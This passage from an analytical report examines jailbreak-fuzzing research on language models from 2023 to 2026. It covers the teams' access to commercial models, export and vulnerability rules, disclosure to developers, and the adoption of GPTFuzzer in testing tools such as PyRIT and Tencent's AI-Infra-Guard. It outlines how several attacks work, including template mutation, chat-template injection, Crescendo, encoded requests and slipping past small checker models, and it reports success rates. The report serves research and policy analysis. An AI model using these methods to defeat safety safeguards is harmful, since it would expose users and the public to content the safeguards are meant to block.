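TemplateFuzz offers the best evidence about the cause of these cuts. Shen and colleagues made their test on commercial services less than a tenth the size of their test on open-weight models, and they blame the cost of APIs. They made the same cut for Qwen-Plus and the two DeepSeek services as for GPT-4 and Gemini, which suggests that price was the main obstacle. The team was in Tianjin and faced no regional restriction on the Chinese services, so if bans had been the main obstacle, it could have tested those services much more thoroughly than the American ones.

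Anyone who downloads a model can edit its chat template, but the commercial services did not allow this, so the team had to develop altered templates on related open-weight models and then insert them through ordinary prompts. This approach is straightforward for Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek, whose makers publish similar models, and fairly easy for Gemini, because Google publishes Gemma. It is less obvious which open-weight model could stand in for GPT-4.

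With five altered templates, the team jailbroke Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Reasoner on all 100 questions, Gemini on 89, DeepSeek-Chat on 81 and GPT-4 on 80. But with only the best template, Qwen-Plus had the lowest success rate of the five, at 40%. The method may suit companies that publish related models, but these results show no clear split between Chinese and American services.

Limits on access also influenced what kind of fuzzer researchers chose to build. Chen and colleagues justify TriageFuzz by citing rate limits, usage quotas, prices and the risk that a provider will suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. TriageFuzz uses an open-weight model to estimate which parts of a prompt are likely to trigger a refusal, so it sends fewer queries to the target model.

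The savings were greatest on the better-defended APIs. Within 25 queries per question, TriageFuzz succeeded on 94% of questions with GPT-3.5, 84% with GPT-4o and 80.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 52%, 5% and 3% for GPTFuzzer. As in RedAgent's tests, the tight limit probably disadvantaged GPTFuzzer.

Chen and colleagues cite Google's and Anthropic's rate limits and OpenAI's warnings about misuse as constraints. These apply to customers everywhere, including American laboratories, which weakens the paper as evidence for the effect of regional bans.

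Mastermind, unlike the other papers, tested closed models on a large scale. Li and colleagues compared five methods on 200 HarmBench requests and 15 models, which took at least 15,000 conversations of up to ten turns, including at least 1,000 each with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then used GPT-5 again, with 50 requests, to test which parts of Mastermind mattered, whereas the GPTFuzzer team had run such tests only on Llama 2. This was extensive access to one of OpenAI's newest models for a team led from a mainland university.

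### Government limits on partnerships

American research-security rules cover partners and funding, but do not restrict which models a team may attack. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required federal agencies to make grant applicants disclose foreign appointments and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred federal research awards to people in foreign talent-recruitment programmes it classes as malign.

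Two American government lists can also make a partnership harder. Anyone sending controlled American technology to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as Huawei, needs a licence, though the rules generally exempt research intended for publication. In January 2025 the Defense Department added Tencent to its list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Neither list forbids an American professor from writing a paper with a Chinese colleague, but a university may decide that the partnership is not worth the scrutiny.

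MasterKey, FuzzLLM, GPTFuzzer and RedAgent, four of the six projects from 2023 and 2024 in the previous section's comparison, each had an author at an American university. None of the five later fuzzers does, and Netflix is the only American institution among their authors' affiliations.

This fits the idea that research-security rules discouraged collaboration, but the evidence is weak because the samples are small and the main disclosure rules were already in place when a Northwestern student spent the summer of 2023 at Ant. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* also found that partnerships between China and the United States still made up the largest share of cross-border co-authorship in AI. Individual career moves, such as Yuekang Li's to Australia, may explain as much as policy does.

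Researchers in Singapore, by contrast, can use the main American models, and the country's universities work freely with Chinese universities. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which represents the country in international work on testing AI. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the centre, is the last of the eight authors of *PAPILLON*.

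According to that paper's acknowledgements, the Singaporean project received funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, China's National Natural Science Foundation, and Ant Group. Ant partly supported one author, Yanjiao Chen, through a research fund it runs with the China Computer Federation, but no author lists Ant as an employer. The acknowledgements do not mention the safety institute, and Lam's two roles are not evidence that it took part.

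China may soon add its own limits. In October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI technologies, which exempt technology already public in papers. Teams would therefore still be free to share a published fuzzer across borders. Unpublished code or results could be harder to share for a team split between, say, Tianjin and Monash, depending on what the final list covers. All five papers appeared before the draft, so it cannot have influenced them.

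### Why the targets changed

OpenAI's block and the spread of Qwen and DeepSeek happened during the same two years, so the timing cannot show which of them changed researchers' choice of models to attack. Looking at who tested which models is more informative.

The 2026 papers include about as many closed American models as the earlier ones did, and TriageFuzz includes three. If restricted access had driven the change, these models should have become rarer, especially in papers by teams entirely within China. Claude's absence from TemplateFuzz might reflect Anthropic's stricter rules, but PAPILLON also omits Claude, and it came out a year before the ownership rule and had authors in Singapore.

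This evidence is incomplete because researchers rarely write about models they wanted to test but could not reach. A team that lost access to Claude might have left it out without comment. The restrictions could also explain why some of the listed models are old versions. They are unlikely to be the main reason teams added Chinese models, because the teams kept testing American models too.

A comparison with an American team supports this. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington and Georgetown University, does not look for jailbreaks but tests whether models keep to an assigned role, such as a tutor who must not give away answers. Its three targets were Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The team faced no regional ban and still included a Chinese open-weight model. The Claude model was about a year old when the paper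 appeared in October 2026, so researchers in the United States test older models too.

A simpler explanation for both groups' choices is that Chinese open-weight models had improved. Qwen comes in many sizes, so a team can check whether a result holds for small and large models from one developer. The smaller versions run on modest equipment. Chen and colleagues normally ran their experiments on a single graphics processor, and Shen and colleagues used four Nvidia A800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market in response to American export controls. S-Eval had shown by 2024 that Qwen was good enough to be worth attacking and was convenient for building a test.

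Open weights matter even more for a method such as TemplateFuzz, which has to edit software that users of closed services cannot access. Llama and Gemma also meet this requirement, so it does not favour Chinese models in particular. Qwen and DeepSeek became standard targets because they joined Llama and Gemma among the obvious choices.

Reviewers' expectations probably explain why the lists of target models are so long. Shen and colleagues point to the range of their 17 targets to answer the possible objection that their results might not generalise. Leaving out a model as prominent as Qwen would have weakened that answer in 2026. The same concern helps explain why old models stay on the lists, because a new fuzzer has to beat earlier ones on familiar tests. Chen and colleagues, for instance, chose HarmBench because many other jailbreak studies use it.

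The *PAPILLON* team must have added its test on Llama 3.3 after the first version of the paper, since Meta released that model three months later. Reviewers may have asked for a newer target, or the team may have added one without being asked.

Company partners had the least visible influence on which models were attacked. OPPO has its own language model, AndesGPT, but it is not among Mastermind's 15 targets. PAPILLON, partly funded by Ant, tested no Ant model, and neither did GPTFuzzer. All three fuzzers from 2026 targeted Alibaba's Qwen, though none has an Alibaba author.

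Company funding may still have paid for more access. Mastermind, which has an author at OPPO, is the only 2026 fuzzer with a company author. It was tested on by far the most closed models, and its test on them was the largest. OPPO's money is a plausible explanation, though the study's design also called for a broad comparison. A company author doesn't guarantee a large budget. Dong and colleagues had a co-author at Netflix and still cut their DALL·E 3 test in half to save money.

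## 2023 to 2026: how findings reached model developers and testing tools

Jailbreak fuzzing spread further through published code than through any other route that outsiders can check. The MasterKey and GPTFuzzer teams both say they warned the developers of chatbots they had jailbroken, but neither describes a developer's response. Microsoft credits GPTFuzzer in the documentation of its own testing tool, and two other open toolkits include versions of GPTFuzzer. Tencent has built a large jailbreak tester partly from academic work, although its technical report cites neither GPTFuzzer nor MasterKey. S-Eval, the benchmark Alibaba helped build, is the clearest link between a published fuzzer and a Chinese company's tests of its own models.

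### What the teams told developers

The MasterKey and GPTFuzzer papers describe the researchers' reports to model developers but no response from them. When researchers report an ordinary software flaw, the maker often confirms it, publishes a patch and credits the finder by name, which lets outsiders check the researchers' account.

Deng and colleagues do not name the providers they contacted, so it is unclear whether Baidu heard about the small test on Ernie.

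The MasterKey team's timing tests suggested that Bing Chat and Bard checked for forbidden keywords while the model was still writing its answer. Deng and colleagues recommended that developers clean up users' inputs, use context to catch encoded requests, and run automated stress tests. This advice would have stayed useful after developers had blocked the team's individual jailbreak prompts.

Yu and colleagues say they informed the makers of closed models about the findings in their GPTFuzzer preprint. Those makers would be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The statement does not cover Meta or the Chinese developers of Baichuan and ChatGLM. A warning could have helped those developers with their next models, but they could not repair copies that people had already downloaded.

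Later versions of GPT-3.5 give a rough idea of what the warning could achieve. The June 2023 version resisted known templates better, but OpenAI released it just as Yu's internship was beginning, too early to be a response to the warning. The January 2024 version came out four months after the preprint, and in the conference tests the fuzzer still got it to answer almost every question. OpenAI may well have blocked the templates it learned about, but it did not stop the method from producing new ones.

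Anthropic later gave rewards to MasterKey's joint first authors, but these cannot have been for the results in the MasterKey paper, which tested no Anthropic model. The rewards are therefore no better as evidence of a response to the paper.

Tencent Zhuque Lab makes a stronger claim about its own disclosures in *About Us*, saying that it helped Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix critical vulnerabilities and that the companies publicly acknowledged this. An acknowledgement from the maker would be better evidence than a sentence in an ethics statement. But the lab does not say that any of these flaws were jailbreaks, and it also looks for ordinary weaknesses in AI software.

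### Whether China's vulnerability rules cover jailbreaks

China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply to hardware and software makers, network operators, and people who look for or publish vulnerabilities in China. A maker must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it.

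The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has offered a remedy, unless they have assessed the need to publish early with the maker and told the authorities. Researchers may not release tools designed for harmful use of such flaws, or give unpublished details to organisations or individuals abroad other than the product's maker.

The rules do not mention language models or jailbreaks, so whether they apply to a chatbot is open to interpretation. One could argue that a chatbot is networked software and that a jailbreak defeats one of its security controls. Some of the testing industry already treats jailbreaks this way. Promptfoo's *Auto-Generated LLM Jailbreaks* (2023) gives GPTFuzzer an entry in a vulnerability database, with an identifier and a list of affected models.

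The comparison is awkward because a normal vulnerability notice identifies the version that contains the fix, whereas no single patch removes this weakness. In the same entry, Promptfoo can only recommend general measures, such as retraining models regularly and checking inputs. A rule that makes researchers wait for a fix works poorly when a complete one may never exist.

The 2021 rules probably do not cover a prompt that only gets a chatbot to write forbidden text. China has separate rules on what generative AI services may produce. A prompt that makes an AI agent run an attacker's code or reveal a password is much closer to the flaws the 2021 rules were written for.

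Cross-border teams would be affected most if the Chinese rules covered jailbreaks. A researcher in Wuhan, for example, could have trouble sharing an unpublished jailbreak of Ernie with a co-author in Singapore. Publishing a fuzzer's code might also raise the question of whether it was a tool for harmful use, although its developers could reply that they built it for testing. Neither the MasterKey nor the GPTFuzzer ethics statement mentions the rules.

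The rules encourage makers to reward people who report flaws. But the MasterKey team's failed attempts to jailbreak Ernie led to suspended accounts, though Baidu may not have known the users were researchers.

### What each team released

Deng and colleagues published only examples of the jailbreaks MasterKey produced. They decided not to release the full set "before issues are properly addressed", but do not explain who would decide when that had happened. They did put the 85 existing jailbreak prompts and their test questions on a website, since many of the prompts were already in circulation.

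Yu and colleagues released much more. In the preprint, they promise to publish all their code and models but to share the new jailbreak templates only with people who have verified educational email addresses. A public copy of the project's repository shows how they carried this out. According to its README file, Yu and colleagues provide the following under a licence that allows almost any use:

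- the fuzzer's code
- the human-written starting templates and the forbidden questions
- replies from Vicuna, ChatGPT and Llama 2, with the team's labels
- the trained judge, which the program downloads automatically

They did not openly release the new templates from their experiments, but researchers can request them by email. The README does not repeat the requirement for an educational address.

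This restriction stops casual visitors from copying the strongest templates, but it does little to stop anyone willing to run the program. According to the README, readers can use the code to make their own templates. A search on GPT-3.5 cost only about five cents per question. The repository also includes results from an example run, so the restriction seems to cover only the templates from the paper's experiments.

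A less obvious risk is that the public dataset contains answers the models should not have given, because the judge had to learn from successful jailbreaks as well as refusals. The team also warns that some labels are wrong, partly because of the stress of reading so much potentially toxic text.

The GPTFuzzer team also presented its work at Geekcon, a Chinese security event, in October 2023, about a month after the preprint. The team announced the talk and live demonstration in its README, and three days later reported winning two awards there. The announcement also promised results on Chinese language models that are not in the paper, so the team probably attacked more Chinese models than the paper lists. The team does not name these models in the README or say whether anyone warned their developers.

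#### The arguments over openness

Yu and colleagues give three reasons for publishing. They argue that a determined team could work out their techniques anyway, because the techniques are simple and earlier papers had hinted at them. They also say that human-written templates were already so effective that a fuzzer adds little harm. They add that developers can use the tool to test and strengthen their own models.

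The argument that the fuzzer adds almost no harm is only partly convincing, because a major advance on human-written prompts would also let attackers do more. The argument holds for ChatGPT, which existing human-written templates could already jailbreak on every question. But the fuzzer also jailbroke Llama-2-7B on all 46 questions that had resisted those templates.

The best argument for caution about publishing the fuzzer is that it gave attackers a working method when developers had no reliable way to stop it. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues explain that a list of banned templates would be incomplete and could block legitimate requests. Retraining a model against known templates is expensive and can miss undiscovered ones.

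But the same problem weakens the case for waiting. Software researchers can hold back an exploit for a few months until most users have installed a patch. If jailbreaks never have a complete fix, MasterKey's condition for release might never be met.

Secrecy also created extra work for other researchers. The FuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer teams both had to build substitutes for MasterKey, whereas other teams could start from GPTFuzzer's original code.

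On balance, withholding the finished templates was a sensible precaution that hindered honest researchers little. Releasing the code mattered more, and it brought the benefit Yu and colleagues hoped for because makers of testing tools adopted it.

### GPTFuzzer in testing tools

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, an open framework for testing generative AI systems, in February 2024. The part that rewrites templates comes from GPTFuzzer, according to PyRIT's code reference (Microsoft, *pyrit.executor.promptgen.fuzzer.FuzzerConverter*), which names all four GPTFuzzer authors, including Ant's Xingwei Lin, and links to their repository.

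The version in PyRIT keeps the tree search and all five of the original ways to rewrite a template, as Microsoft's *Prompt Generators* shows. The example there replaces the original judge with a general language model that answers a true-or-false question about each reply, which makes the fuzzer easier to use on new topics. The original judge worked poorly on some questions and in other languages, according to the team's README.

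Microsoft marks the GPTFuzzer generator as optional and says it is included for reference because it can be slow. Its inclusion is good evidence that Microsoft's engineers studied and adapted the work, but not that they routinely use it on Microsoft's products. It also does not show that disclosure worked. GPTFuzzer's target lists include no Microsoft chatbot, so Microsoft was not an obvious recipient of the team's warning, and Microsoft's documentation cites the public paper and code.

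EasyJailbreak, a toolkit from a team led by Fudan University researchers, makes published attacks available through one interface. Its *Attacker Module* lists 11 methods and describes its GPTFuzzer module as based on the original code. The list also includes Tencent AI Lab's CipherChat and an attack that translates harmful requests into other languages. The code for the translation attack comes from a Singapore group at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. The list does not include MasterKey.

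The EasyJailbreak module's default limit is 100 queries, well below the original 500, so a researcher who keeps the default could get weaker results from GPTFuzzer than its authors did.

PandaGuard's documentation describes another version of GPTFuzzer, in the `panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack` package. This version has separate parts for choosing and rewriting templates, accepts a set of starting templates, and uses a judge that returns 0 or 1. The documentation cites the GPTFuzzer paper.

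The clearest example of commercial adoption is Keysight, an American maker of testing equipment. In June 2026 it added eight GPTFuzzer-based tests to BreakingPoint, its product for testing network security. According to Keysight's *Breaking LLMs with Fuzzing*, each test picks a harmful question at random and sends it in five altered prompts over separate web connections. Customers can then see whether their security equipment detects or blocks the traffic. The tests check the defences around a model, whereas GPTFuzzer was designed to find prompts that the model itself would answer.

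Keysight also ran the fuzzer on three models, using 50 questions. It reports success rates of 100% for Vicuna-13B, 75.8% for Llama-2-7B and 2% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The Llama figure cannot come from a single run of 50 questions, since 75.8% of 50 is not a whole number. The Llama result still fits the expectation that a downloaded model stays vulnerable for years after researchers publish an attack on it.

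For gpt-oss-120b, one question in 50 counted as a jailbreak. In Keysight's published example, someone who wants to protect a car asks how thieves break in, and the model gives a general list of common methods. A reasonable judge might call that a helpful answer to a harmless question, in which case the fuzzer may not have jailbroken the model at all. OpenAI had clearly made this model much harder to attack with 2023 methods, but the test cannot show whether the GPTFuzzer researchers contributed by warning the company.

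Keysight's marketing overstates the original paper's result on GPT-4. Keysight writes that the paper achieved a success rate of over 90% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Yu and colleagues report only that the rate on GPT-4 was above 60%, even with five templates.

| Tool | Form in which GPTFuzzer appears | Searches for new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft PyRIT | Adapted generator, marked optional | Yes |
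| EasyJailbreak | Module based on the original code | Yes |
| PandaGuard | Attack module citing the paper | Yes |
| Keysight BreakingPoint | Eight tests with altered prompts | No search described |
| Promptfoo | Entry in a vulnerability database | No |

Promptfoo also makes a testing tool, but its database entry does not show that the tool runs GPTFuzzer.

### Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard

AI-Infra-Guard is an open-source testing tool from Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security lab the company set up in 2019. Much of the tool scans for weaknesses in the software around a model, such as exposed servers and malicious add-ons for AI agents, but it also tests models for jailbreaks. The lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) describes how a user connects a model, chooses a set of test prompts and receives a score with a record of each successful attack. The user can then retrain the model or its filters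 on those records.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the jailbreak tests in more detail. One language model creates or disguises the attacks, the target model replies, and another model judges the reply. The user chooses a type of harm, an attack method and a way to measure success. The tool has more than 26 attack methods, called operators, and 16 datasets with about 7,248 prompts in total.

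Running 26 methods on every prompt would produce 188,448 attacks, not counting the extra messages in longer conversations. Most users would presumably choose a smaller combination. The number of methods is somewhat arbitrary, because the team's much shorter list includes a family of about 70 ways to encode text.

Tencent's *A.I.G* added 26 methods to its collection on 21 May 2026, six of them for conversations with several turns, and nine more on 18 June, according to the project's README. These additions came almost three years after GPTFuzzer and CipherChat appeared.

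#### Which parts came from academic papers

Yang and colleagues built the jailbreak tester on DeepTeam, an open-source framework from the company Confident AI. They say it is valuable because it brings many existing techniques together, and they do not present it as a new kind of attack.

Three of its attacks on longer conversations come from academic papers, which the team cites. Crescendo starts with innocent requests and gradually approaches the forbidden one, going back to an earlier point if the model refuses. Tree of Attacks explores several lines of prompts and expands the most promising. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered prompts until one works. None of the cited papers is by the GPTFuzzer or MasterKey researchers.

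Tree of Attacks is the most similar of the three to GPTFuzzer, since both use a judge's scores to decide which branch to explore. But similar methods can have separate origins, and Yang and colleagues credit the Tree of Attacks paper. Their reference list includes neither GPTFuzzer nor MasterKey. They compare their tool with PyRIT, which contains a version of GPTFuzzer, so they could easily have come across GPTFuzzer there.

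The links between the tool and earlier research vary in strength:

| Part of AI-Infra-Guard | Likely origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic jailbreak framework | DeepTeam | Yang and colleagues name it as their base |
| Crescendo, Tree of Attacks, Best-of-N | Papers with the same names | Cited in the technical report |
| SafeBench, 2,300 prompts | Benchmark led by Zonghao Ying | Cited, and Ying is also an author of the Tencent report |
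| AdvBench, 520 prompts | 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others | Paper cited for its attack method |
| JADE-db, 122 prompts | JADE, a Fudan University platform | Matching name |
| Encoded requests | Possibly CipherChat | Same reasoning, but no citation |

Yang and colleagues justify encoded requests with CipherChat's argument that safety training mostly covers ordinary text. The idea could plausibly have come directly from the CipherChat team at Tencent AI Lab, but the technical report does not mention that project. It could equally have come from DeepTeam or another public source.

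Tencent's connection to Fudan is more promising. Whitzard AI, a research team at Fudan, develops the JADE platform and releases datasets and tools from it. Tencent also thanks Fudan professor Zhemin Yang and three others at the university in its README for research contributions and technical support. Tencent does not specify what they contributed, so it may have obtained JADE-db through this partnership or simply downloaded it.

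SafeBench and a dataset called cnsafe, with 3,030 prompts, make up almost three quarters of the collection. SafeBench is therefore one of the largest academic contributions to the tool. Yang and colleagues give no source for cnsafe, but its name suggests that it tests Chinese safety requirements, and they describe some of their large datasets as compliance sets.

### Safety testing inside Chinese companies

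Chinese regulation creates steady demand for such datasets. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document with more specific tests. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

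Under TC260-003, providers should maintain at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers should be acceptable. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of a sample of these.

A provider can meet these targets with a fixed set of questions and a reliable way to judge the answers. S-Eval's 10,000 plain questions in Chinese suit this kind of test well, though the benchmark uses its own list of risks. A jailbreak fuzzer tests whether someone who keeps changing the wording can eventually defeat the model's safeguards, and a company could meet the numerical targets without running one. The standards therefore help explain demand for safety benchmarks better than they explain interest in fuzzing.

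Alibaba's use of S-Eval on its own models is the clearest example of academic work in a company's testing. The benchmark includes templates credited to Yu and colleagues, so GPTFuzzer work may have reached Alibaba's internal tests, depending on whether the company used that part of S-Eval. Even then, Alibaba would have been using ready-made templates without running the fuzzer.

Ant Group had the best opportunity to turn GPTFuzzer into a product, since it had hosted the internship. In September 2023, the month the preprint appeared, Ant announced Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), a system for testing language models and filtering their inputs and outputs. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because companies across the industry were developing similar products that year. Yu and colleagues mention no Ant product in their acknowledgements or README, though Lin, Yu's adviser at Ant, could still have passed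 on what he learned without leaving a public trace.

Tencent says the organisations using AI-Infra-Guard include DeepSeek, the phone maker OPPO, Lenovo, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and, apparently, Ant International, a Singapore-based affiliate of Ant Group. The list does not show which functions each organisation uses. DeepSeek, for example, might have tested its models for jailbreaks or only scanned its servers for outdated software.

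Microsoft's PyRIT is the documented case of a company product that draws on a published jailbreak fuzzer, with code adapted from a project that Ant had supported. Neither Alibaba's use of S-Eval nor Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has been shown to involve a Chinese product derived from such a fuzzer.

### From companies to universities

Company researchers also brought practical knowledge to academic work, as when Ant's Lin joined GPTFuzzer and Alibaba researchers worked on S-Eval. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard extends this exchange to more universities. Besides the Fudan group, Tencent thanks a professor and five others at Peking University. The tool is free to use and modify, and outside researchers can submit new datasets or write add-ons with their own attacks. A university team could therefore make a new jailbreak available to the tool's users without joining Tencent or writing a joint paper.

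The technical report lists Ying as a core contributor responsible for security evaluation and writing, but the project's June README does not name Ying among its core members. A benchmark's author therefore helped with a company tool, but it is unclear whether Ying joined Tencent after working on SafeBench, as an employee or intern, or collaborated informally from outside.

Companies also know which defences are affordable at scale. In its 2025 article, Tencent Zhuque Lab explains that developers often use a small model to check the inputs and outputs of a larger one, because a more capable checker would cost too much and slow the service down. An attacker can exploit this gap by writing a request that only the larger model understands. Academic fuzzers normally measure whether an attack works, but not how much a company could spend to stop it. Tencent's description gives university researchers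 the more practical problem of improving the small checker without making every conversation much more expensive.

Some of those researchers may already use Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Its README lists Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Wuhan and Nanyang among the universities that use the tool, but does not specify whether the Nanyang users are connected to the MasterKey group.
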